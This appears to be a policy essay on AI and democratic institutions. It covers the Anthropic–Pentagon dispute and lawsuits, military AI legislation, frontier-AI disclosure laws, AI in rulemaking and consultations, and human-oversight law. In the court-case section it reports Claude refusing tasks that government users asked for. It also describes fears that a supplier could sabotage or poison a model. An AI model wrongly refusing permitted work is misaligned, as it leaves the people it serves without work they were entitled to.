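The Pentagon's case rests on the widely accepted principle that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight. An unelected supplier that adds its own limits takes over part of that decision. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. According to Michael, the company's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A crew with 17 seconds to stop a missile could not make that call. Joel Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier creates operational uncertainty by keeping control over lawful military uses.

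Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. His objection to autonomous weapons was technical. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and believed the model was not yet reliable enough for work in which a mistake might kill someone. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible things "existing law was not written to address".

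To illustrate his point, suppose an agency lawfully holds location records on a million people, and an analyst needs a day to piece together one person's movements, friends and habits. Doing this for everyone would take one analyst about 4,000 years of work, so the agency has to choose whom to investigate. A language model could remove that limit without any change in the law. The criticism that growth erodes control is strongest here, because the size of the task used to protect people, so legislatures never had to write that protection into law.

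Anthropic's position also has weaknesses. Lin's order records what Anthropic believed about Claude's reliability but gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Private executives set the limits and could relax them without a vote. The limits also allowed systems such as Maven, because an officer formally approves each target.

Both sides relied on the fact that nobody can fully predict what the model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and treated this as a possible reason to exclude the supplier. Amodei had treated much the same problem as a reason not to let Claude kill unsupervised. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If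 so, the Pentagon has the same reason to be careful with the models that replace Claude.

Several members of Congress took a third position, that Congress should set the limits itself, and introduced bills to do so. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and a statute would bind every supplier and outlast any one defense secretary. "All lawful uses" would then mean uses within limits that legislators had debated, and a company would have less reason to add its own. But Congress is slow and knows less about the models than the Pentagon or the companies that make them. It would struggle, for example, to set an acceptable error rate for an autonomous weapon without seeing the test results.

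### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | District Court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military computer systems | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
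| Also at issue | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Nothing further |
| First ruling | 26 March: measures suspended | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also held that section 3252 covers adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, and that arguing openly over a contract does not make a company an adversary. The government could still choose another supplier, but the sanctions went much further. Anthropic expected them to cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its agreement.

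The government's whole written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could do neither, because an installed model does not change and the company has no access to it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might "poison" a future version instead.

Other evidence made the fear of sabotage hard to believe. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The government also told the court that contractors could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk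 “Designation”*, even though a saboteur could do a lot of damage that way.

The Washington judges viewed the dispute differently. In April they declined to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference with military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld it, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's opinions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They also found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down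 and cause operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court considered only military purchasing, while Lin was also judging a ban covering every agency and a boycott by every military contractor, which the government barely tried to defend. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is installed, and the appeals court stressed that the model may refuse a task by itself. Both are true, because training can leave a model with habits that later take effect without anyone intervening. The only refusals Lin describes came from a commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

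Testing reduces the risk of such refusals but cannot remove it. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would miss the fault about nine times out of ten, yet a military that made 100,000 requests a day would get about ten wrong refusals daily. The Pentagon was right to worry about this, but it can be remedied with more testing or a different model, without calling the supplier an adversary.

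Military use of Claude remains barred, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider sanctions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

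### What each party knew about Claude

Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude and where the model failed in the company's own tests, but it could not read the military's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring program assigned to them. The people who knew most about the model's weaknesses therefore had no regular way to find out whether soldiers were running into them. An Anthropic executive who questioned the use of Claude in one operation raised the matter with a software vendor. Michael's memo cited this as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

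Cloud companies and military contractors acted as intermediaries between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They ran security tests on each new version of Claude and built it into their own products, so they probably saw more of its use than Anthropic did, though they understood less about its training. The court record contains little about what they learned.

The Pentagon tested each version of Claude with prompts that imitated real tasks and compared the answers with people's. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. The department therefore probably had the best evidence of how well Claude does military work, but Lin's order contains none of the results. The people who decided on the sanctions do not seem to have had this evidence. Under the Pentagon's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating the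 contract, and he was wrong about Anthropic's access to the model.

Congress knew less than anyone else involved. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out. Congress did not ask for more, so the committees are partly to blame for knowing so little.

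The dispute is fairly good evidence that knowledge of large AI systems is concentrated in a few organisations, though none of them had all of it. The model's opacity explains only part of the problem. Military secrecy also kept information from Anthropic, and officials withheld information from Congress by leaving a page out of a letter.

The sanctions could make matters worse by depriving Congress of one of its few sources of information outside the Pentagon. If a company loses billions after saying that its product is unfit for a task, its competitors have a reason to say less about theirs. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened "professional debate" among the people who understand the technology best.

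At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," and she and Judge Katsas suggested that its unpredictability could justify Hegseth's decision. Opacity helped the government here, whereas in the Dutch SyRI case judges struck down a system partly because the state would not explain it. If a court defers to officials because a technology is hard to understand, officials gain more freedom as the technology becomes harder to understand.

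### The Senate committee's rules

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence act, which includes new rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The rules largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority agreed to include, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

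The draft would write into law Directive 3000.09's requirements for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and weapons reviews, which are now only Pentagon policy. It also adds detail that the directive lacks. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records might have settled some of the open questions about Minab. A new repository would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban.

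On autonomous weapons, the committee sided mostly with the Pentagon and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. It addressed part of Anthropic's concern by requiring tests in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that would oversee those tests by two-thirds, so it may not have enough staff. On domestic surveillance, where Anthropic had a stronger argument that the law is out of date, the draft is less specific than rival Democratic bills. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

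The committee produced these rules within 15 weeks of the break with Anthropic, which is quick for a legislature and counts against the idea that Congress cannot keep up. But the rules were still far from binding. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes separate House and Senate versions of the act in mid-July, with the House generally friendlier to industry. Unlike Hegseth's order on "any lawful use", the act needs both chambers to agree on one text and the president to sign it, and negotiators can drop any provision along the way.

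### What developers must disclose

Legislators can also demand information from the companies, and American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The largest must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison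 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Legislators can read a company's promises in its published framework, but an audit can show whether the company keeps them. The Illinois law should therefore add the most to what a state legislature knows, provided its members can read the audit findings. From 2027, California's emergency services office must also send the state's legislature a yearly summary of reported incidents, with the companies' names removed. None of this would have settled the argument over Claude, because SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the most relevant tests of military use belong to the Pentagon.

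The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives Congress no right to see the auditors' findings.

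Three federal proposals would go further, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

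Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would probably uncover the most, since they would be on the premises and could see test results before a company decided what to publish. But they would work for the executive branch, which already knew more about Claude than it told Congress in March. Legislators would learn more if the regulator had to send its findings, and the Pentagon its own test results, to the relevant committees, in classified form where necessary.

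## AI in public consultations and law-making

Legislatures and government agencies have begun to use AI. Politicians use it to write speeches, campaigners use it to write letters, and officials use it to sort the public's replies to consultations. The extra AI-generated text could overload these bodies, and software that reads or writes for them could let them bypass deliberation. So far the evidence for the second risk is stronger, and much of it comes from American agencies that want to repeal regulations quickly.

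### Eighty-two million amendments

The most extreme attempt to overload a legislature predates language models. In September 2015 Roberto Calderoli, a senator from Italy's Northern League, submitted 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform that would have greatly weakened the Senate. The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015) explains that his program generated them by changing a letter or a full stop in the same sentence. The rules required officials to print each amendment on its own sheet, which would have used an estimated 412 tonnes of paper.

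Calderoli later withdrew about 10 million amendments. At one minute per vote, the rest would have kept the Senate voting day and night for 138 years. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, ruled them inadmissible, Adnkronos reports, and the Senate passed the reform in October. Italian voters rejected it in a referendum the following year.

The flood of amendments failed because they were obviously meaningless. But a presiding officer who can discard 72 million amendments at once can discard a few serious ones with them, and so gains control over the agenda. FIRSTonline reports that staff had also spent that summer cataloguing an earlier batch of 513,449 amendments to the same reform. The Senate has since experimented with an AI system for managing amendments, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU).

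### Speeches and parliamentary questions

Language models can vary both the argument and the punctuation of a text, which makes their output harder for people to recognise. About one word in ten spoken in British parliamentary debates comes from text drafted with AI, according to an Economist analysis reprinted in Croatia as *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026). The same analysis put the figure at about one in five for Canada and Australia, as reported in Smith's *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (2026).

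The Economist used a detector called Pangram. Smith, who reports on the Canadian parliament, suspects that the figure for Canada is too high, because detectors make mistakes and many MPs read out formulaic speeches supplied by their party leaders. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, tested the same detector on 600 extracts from speeches in the Welsh parliament. It flagged none of the 300 that predate ChatGPT, so its false-alarm rate on such speeches is probably below 1 per cent. It flagged 43 of the 300 later extracts, and the share flagged rose from 1 per cent in 2024–25 to 15 per cent in early 2026 and 27 per cent after that year's election.

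These figures matter more for the quality of debate than for its speed. A member who reads out an argument without having thought about it can't easily defend it or change their mind, though this was already true of speeches written by party staff. The figures don't show that parliaments have slowed down, since a speech takes as long to deliver whoever wrote it. In *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (Ritchie and Baxter, 2026), some Canadian members said AI was useful for research, while the Liberal MP Greg Fergus thought it a poor tool for people who are supposed to represent their constituents. Allen proposes that members declare how they use AI.

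Written questions are more likely to cause a backlog, because officials have to research an answer to each one. House of Commons clerks now use an AI feature that lists earlier questions at least 80 per cent similar to a new one, then decide whether the new one is a duplicate. When the Conservative MP Kevin Hollinrake asked how accurate the feature was, the reply in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) described it as helpful but gave no error rate. Someone could also use a language model to reword an old question until it fell below the threshold, and the clerks would then have to spot the duplicate themselves.

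### A hundred thousand comments

American agencies receive far more text than most parliaments do. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it and consider the comments before making the rule final. Spending three minutes on each of 100,000 comments would take officials 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

People sent agencies large numbers of fake comments before language models could write them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student submitted with software. Officials would have needed about 650 staff-years to read all 22 million at three minutes each.

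Agencies cope with large numbers of comments because officials must respond to the significant arguments rather than count comments as votes. 10,000 copies of a letter contain no more arguments than one copy. Software can group identical letters, but this works less well if a language model has worded each one differently.

In 2025 Southern California's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 emails against a plan to phase out gas heating appliances, and its board narrowly voted the plan down. The Los Angeles Times reported the next year that a campaign had generated the emails with an AI-powered platform. When staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they had not written to the agency. The emails may have misled the board about how many residents objected, though they did not noticeably slow the decision. The board might have rejected the plan anyway, since opponents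 also lobbied board members in the usual ways.

### Choosing regulations to repeal

In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations. A presentation dated 1 July listed about 100,000 as candidates for elimination, based on the tool's review and some staff feedback, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. The presentation also credited the tool with writing "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

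TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development in under two weeks. If ten lawyers had checked them over ten working days, one lawyer could have spent about 44 minutes on each section, enough to read a short one and look up the statute behind it. Reviewing all 100,000 candidates at that pace would take about 43 staff-years, so 43 lawyers working on nothing else could finish within a year.

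How officials frame a review can matter as much as how long it lasts. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents about SweetREX, a tool DOGE presented to the housing department that summer. SweetREX would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each regulation. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. But under the instructions, staff were to treat deletion as "the default case" and give reasons in a spreadsheet if they disagreed.

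Under these instructions, keeping a regulation takes more work than deleting it. Suppose a reviewer has 40 recommended deletions to check in a day, or 12 minutes for each. If a well-argued objection takes an hour to write, each one uses the time available for five regulations. A conscientious reviewer could therefore let weak recommendations through even if they don't trust the software. A neutral procedure would require a written reason both for keeping a regulation and for deleting it.

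FedScoop's source could not tell whether the department had changed any rule because of SweetREX. Neither the documents nor the official journal of regulations would show this, and the department's public list of AI uses does not mention the tool. Skerry (2026) explains in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a paper for the campaign group Public Citizen, that Congress requires agencies to keep such lists. The Dutch algorithm register has a similar weakness because agencies write their own entries.

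Other agencies are more open about their plans. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can pick regulations to rescind and draft the rescission documents.

### A draft rule in 20 minutes

The US Department of Transportation plans to write new regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. The department's rules cover matters such as aircraft safety and gas pipelines, and staff can spend months or years on one. According to meeting notes obtained by ProPublica, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write a draft. He also told colleagues that they didn't need "the perfect rule on XYZ" and wanted rules that were "good enough".

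In December 2025, more than 100 of the department's employees watched a demonstration of Gemini. The presenter said it could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and asked the audience for a topic. Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. Another concluded that the staff's job would become proofreading. According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

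Language models have improved since then, and an experienced official who saves a month on drafting could spend it examining the evidence. But the department has fewer people to do this. Its workforce of 57,000 has lost almost 4,000 people under the second Trump administration, including more than 100 lawyers. Zerzan also seemed to want to use the time saved to write more rules, and described the aim as "flooding the zone". Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called its claim "a marketing thing".

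If agencies produce many more rules, they could overload the people who comment on them. Suppose a safety charity has two lawyers who each need five days to analyse a proposal. In a comment period of 40 working days, they can respond to 16 proposals. If agencies publish 100 at once, the charity must ignore 84 of them or use AI to write comments. The agencies might then use AI to read those comments, and hardly anyone on either side would have considered the arguments.

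### Challenges in court

Opponents of a careless repeal can challenge it in American courts. An agency usually has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to create one, and give its reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because the department had not justified it adequately. The same principle applies if a language model writes the justification. Former officials warned in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) that courts could overturn actions associated with AI.

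Opponents first have to find out that an agency used AI. In an abstract published by Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that readers may not detect it. Judges also generally presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless someone produces evidence otherwise. Dooling treats secrecy about authorship as long-standing, since the public has rarely known which officials or contractors drafted a rule. But it was easier to accept when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing.

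Two groups have therefore sued for information. Democracy Forward asked a court to order four agencies to release records about AI in deregulation. The agencies, including the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (2026), denied the allegations in January. Student Defense sued the Department of Education over its alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments. Neither suit seeks to strike down a regulation.

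Even a cooperative agency may be unable to explain its model. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, argues that courts need to know how a model was trained to judge whether improper factors influenced it. The rules for buying commercial software make this information difficult to get. An agency can avoid part of the problem by using AI only for tasks whose results its staff can check against the original text, such as finding every comment that mentions a particular clause.

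Several agencies already use AI to sort comments. Lee reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to label each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral. That label leaves out the commenter's argument, which the agency is legally obliged to consider. Skerry quotes a further concern that written replies legally count as a sign that officials have engaged with a comment. This was reasonable when someone had to read a comment to answer it, but a language model can now write a convincing reply to a point that no official has seen.

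### How Consult sorts responses

The British government has published much more about its own comment-sorting tool, called Consult. It holds about 600 public consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials normally read some of the responses, draw up a list of common themes, and then go through every response and tick the themes that appear in it. Consult takes over most of this work in four steps:

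1. Software groups all the answers to a question and proposes themes.
2. Officials edit the list and approve it.
3. A language model assigns each answer to one or more themes.
4. Officials check the assignments and correct them.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as those offered in beauty salons. They work for the government unit that built Consult. Six reviewers checked every answer, and the evaluators measured how well Consult agreed with them using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer adds C, the score is 0.8.

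The UK government later used Consult for an independent review of the water industry in England and Wales. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* says Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240.

| | Cosmetic procedures | Water industry |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 2,200 | More than 50,000 |
| F1, Consult and reviewers | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 |
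| F1, two sets of reviewers | 0.81, in an earlier test | 0.74 |
| Human checking | Every answer, typically 23 seconds each | 22 hours in total |

Consult therefore agrees with people roughly as well as they agree with each other. The Scottish result may overstate this agreement, because the reviewers saw Consult's answers before giving their own, and they left 60 per cent unchanged. Someone who starts from a plausible list is more likely to accept it than to produce the same list independently. The water evaluation is more convincing because it also compared two groups of experts with each other.

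The government's headline comparison for the water review is weaker than it looks. Consult matched one or both groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups matched each other 55 per cent of the time, but Consult had two chances to match. If it had matched each group 60 per cent of the time, independently, it would have matched at least one of them 84 per cent of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and Consult still does well on them.

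Reviewers in Scotland thought the AI tool Consult reduced their bias and left them more time to work out what the responses meant for policy. Its code is also open source, so more people can examine it and learn how officials analyse a consultation.

### What officials miss when they read themes

The evaluators considered the ranking of themes more important than exact counts, because ministers mostly want to know what concerned people most. They found that Consult's errors had a negligible effect on the ranking. On one question, however, Consult's top theme led the second by 318 mentions to 277, but after the reviewers' corrections the second led by 329 to 250. In four of the six questions, at least one theme moved four or five places. Consult's errors would rarely mislead a minister who acted only on the top few themes, but they could change which concern appeared most common.

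Unusual arguments are a bigger problem. Consult applied the label "Other", for reasons outside the approved list, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the reviewers added it, Consult had applied "No Reason Given", so officials received results that wrongly showed some people as having given no reason. People were partly responsible, since the reviewers later found that many of the missing reasons had been on Consult's original long list before it was shortened. The reviewers had also sometimes chosen "Other" by mistake or to record general disapproval.

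Suppose the Scottish proposals would have accidentally banned a laser treatment used on burn scars, and only one nurse pointed this out. Her warning could prevent an embarrassing mistake, but it would rank last by frequency. If Consult filed it under "patient safety" with hundreds of other answers, an official who read only the totals would never learn of it. Someone who read every response probably would, although a tired analyst could miss it.

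Reviewers in Scotland checked every answer quickly, spending longer on longer ones. The water review could not have been checked in the same way, because 22 hours is enough for only about 3,400 answers at 23 seconds each. Reading 50,000 would take 319 hours, or eight or nine weeks of one person's work. That is a modest amount of work for a review that led the government to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The review team read the responses from interested organisations in detail, so a person was certain to read a water company's argument but not necessarily a customer's.

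Officials could reduce this gap by asking the software to find responses that do not fit the main themes. According to the UK government's evaluation, a second government tool has analysed 200,000 responses, looks for unusual insights as well as main themes, and saves 50 to 70 per cent in cost and time. If officials spent a tenth of the hours saved reading the oddest responses in full, they would be more likely to notice the nurse's warning than under the old system. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every answer, but they did not yet trust the tool without human checks.

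### The Habermas Machine

Consult summarises what people already think, whereas researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to help people reach agreement. They named it the "Habermas Machine" after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that legitimate decisions come from free argument among equals. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

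People in each small group wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several statements that the group might support. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose a winner by simulating a vote. The participants then wrote criticisms of the winning statement, the system revised it, and the participants judged the result.

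For comparison, a human mediator wrote a statement from the same opinions. Participants preferred the machine's version 56 per cent of the time and rated it clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the exercise. The revisions gave weight to the minority's criticisms, so the final statements did not simply repeat the majority's view. The researchers found similar results with about 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

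The system had a modest advantage over the human mediators, who were other participants rather than professionals. The participants never spoke to one another, so the experiment shows only that AI can help write a compromise, which is one part of deliberation. The system also did not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. In a real dispute, someone would have to decide who ran the system and whether the losing side could inspect it.

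However, the participants kept their control, since they wrote the opinions, criticised the draft and could reject the final text. The system could also serve many groups at once, whereas trained mediators are scarce. A city that wanted 10,000 residents to deliberate in groups of five would need 2,000 sessions, which would take one mediator 1,000 days at two sessions a day.

### Have AI-assisted assemblies changed the law?

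The Habermas Machine trials did not contribute to any binding decision. Later projects have worked with governments, usually in an advisory role. In 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for the area's future, and Google software summarised the results for local leaders. The exercise was closer to a large online survey than to a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study a subject and discuss it before making recommendations.

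The best evidence of an effect on legislation comes from Taiwan. In March 2024 its digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly selected citizens to discuss fraud and false information online. They met in small video groups on a Stanford University platform that managed the discussion automatically. Participants supported stricter duties for internet platforms, and in July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to verify advertisers. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the assembly, has credited it with helping to build support for the law.

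Fraudulent advertisements had already angered many Taiwanese, however, so the legislature might have acted without the assembly. The software mainly gave people turns to speak and kept the conversation moving, which a human moderator could have done at greater cost. AI probably made the meeting easier to organise, but there is no good evidence that it changed what the participants recommended. The legislators still debated the law and could have rejected it.

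Consult has been more directly connected to government decisions. The Scottish consultation informed a bill on cosmetic procedures, and the British government says that Consult sped up its decision to abolish Ofwat. But nobody has shown that officials would have decided differently if they had read the responses themselves.

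## Legal duties of human oversight and experiments that test them

European law restricts decisions about people made by software alone. From December 2027 it will also require trained staff to oversee many of the AI systems that could do the most harm. Both rules rest on the assumption that a person who checks a machine's output can tell when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this on civil servants, bankers, doctors and members of the public, and found that how well reviewers spot errors depends on the task and on what they know.

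### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

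An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result. Data protection regulators reject this unless the employee's involvement is meaningful. The case is harder when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman whose bank had turned her down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated hers. The agency gave her the score and a general description of the method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

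The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. If the judges had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it had decided nothing, nobody would have owed the woman an explanation under these rules, since the bank did not know how the score worked.

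Suppose two banks each receive 200 applications from people with low scores. Officers at the first bank refuse 196. Officers at the second read the files, find good reasons to lend to 80, and refuse 120. The court set no figure, but the score very probably counts as the decision at the first bank and probably does not at the second. The legal test is how heavily people rely on a machine, whether or not its score is accurate. Automation bias is reliance that the evidence does not justify, so the first bank's officers may not show it.

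In February 2025 the same court ruled, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a result. Giving them a complex formula does not meet this duty. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the secrecy against the person's right to an explanation, whereas the judges in the SyRI case ruled without ever seeing the risk model.

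### Britain's 2025 change

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now let software alone make a significant decision about a person on most legal grounds. It must tell the person and allow them to comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

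The British text is firmer than the European one in one respect, because the statute itself treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", whereas in the EU that reading comes from regulators. But ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but need not follow it.

Defenders of the change can argue that it removes the reason to employ a clerk who approves everything. An openly automated decision with a good appeal may serve people better than that clerk would. But an appeal only helps people who request one. In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients contacted the department. Suppose a council's software wrongly refuses 300 people a housing payment and the same proportion request a review. Even if the reviewers correct every mistake that reaches them, 180 people go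 without the money.

### What Article 14 demands

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than the GDPR, because it describes what the person in the loop must be able to do. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software that helps to decide on benefits, jobs, loans and asylum claims. Providers, the companies that develop such a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

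- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For software that identifies people at a distance, such as facial recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

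The European Commission adds in its guidance that deployers, the organisations that use a system, must assign oversight to people they have equipped for the task. These duties resemble the tracing condition, since they require someone who understands the system. But Article 14 sets no minimum review time, so a benefits office could train its staff well and give them a stop button, yet allow them only 20 seconds to review each claim.

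Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's warning about over-reliance is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it puts the duty on the right party. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as how an office organises and motivates its staff. A breach would also be hard to prove, because a regulator must know the right answer to show that an overseer wrongly deferred to the machine, and many decisions have no known right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

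Companies and agencies do not have to follow Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a month before that date legislators adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This postponed the article to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A public authority that already has a high-risk system by the relevant date, and does not change its design significantly, has until August 2030 to comply. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to governments that were slow to set up supervisors. Organisations also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI; they only have to take measures that support such knowledge.

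The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's main rule on oversight will take effect more than six and a half years later. The Dutch benefits office adopted its risk model in days. This gap is evidence that AI adoption bypasses democratic deliberation. However, the GDPR has applied throughout, and standards committees and national governments caused the latest delay, after elected legislators had finished their work in 2024.

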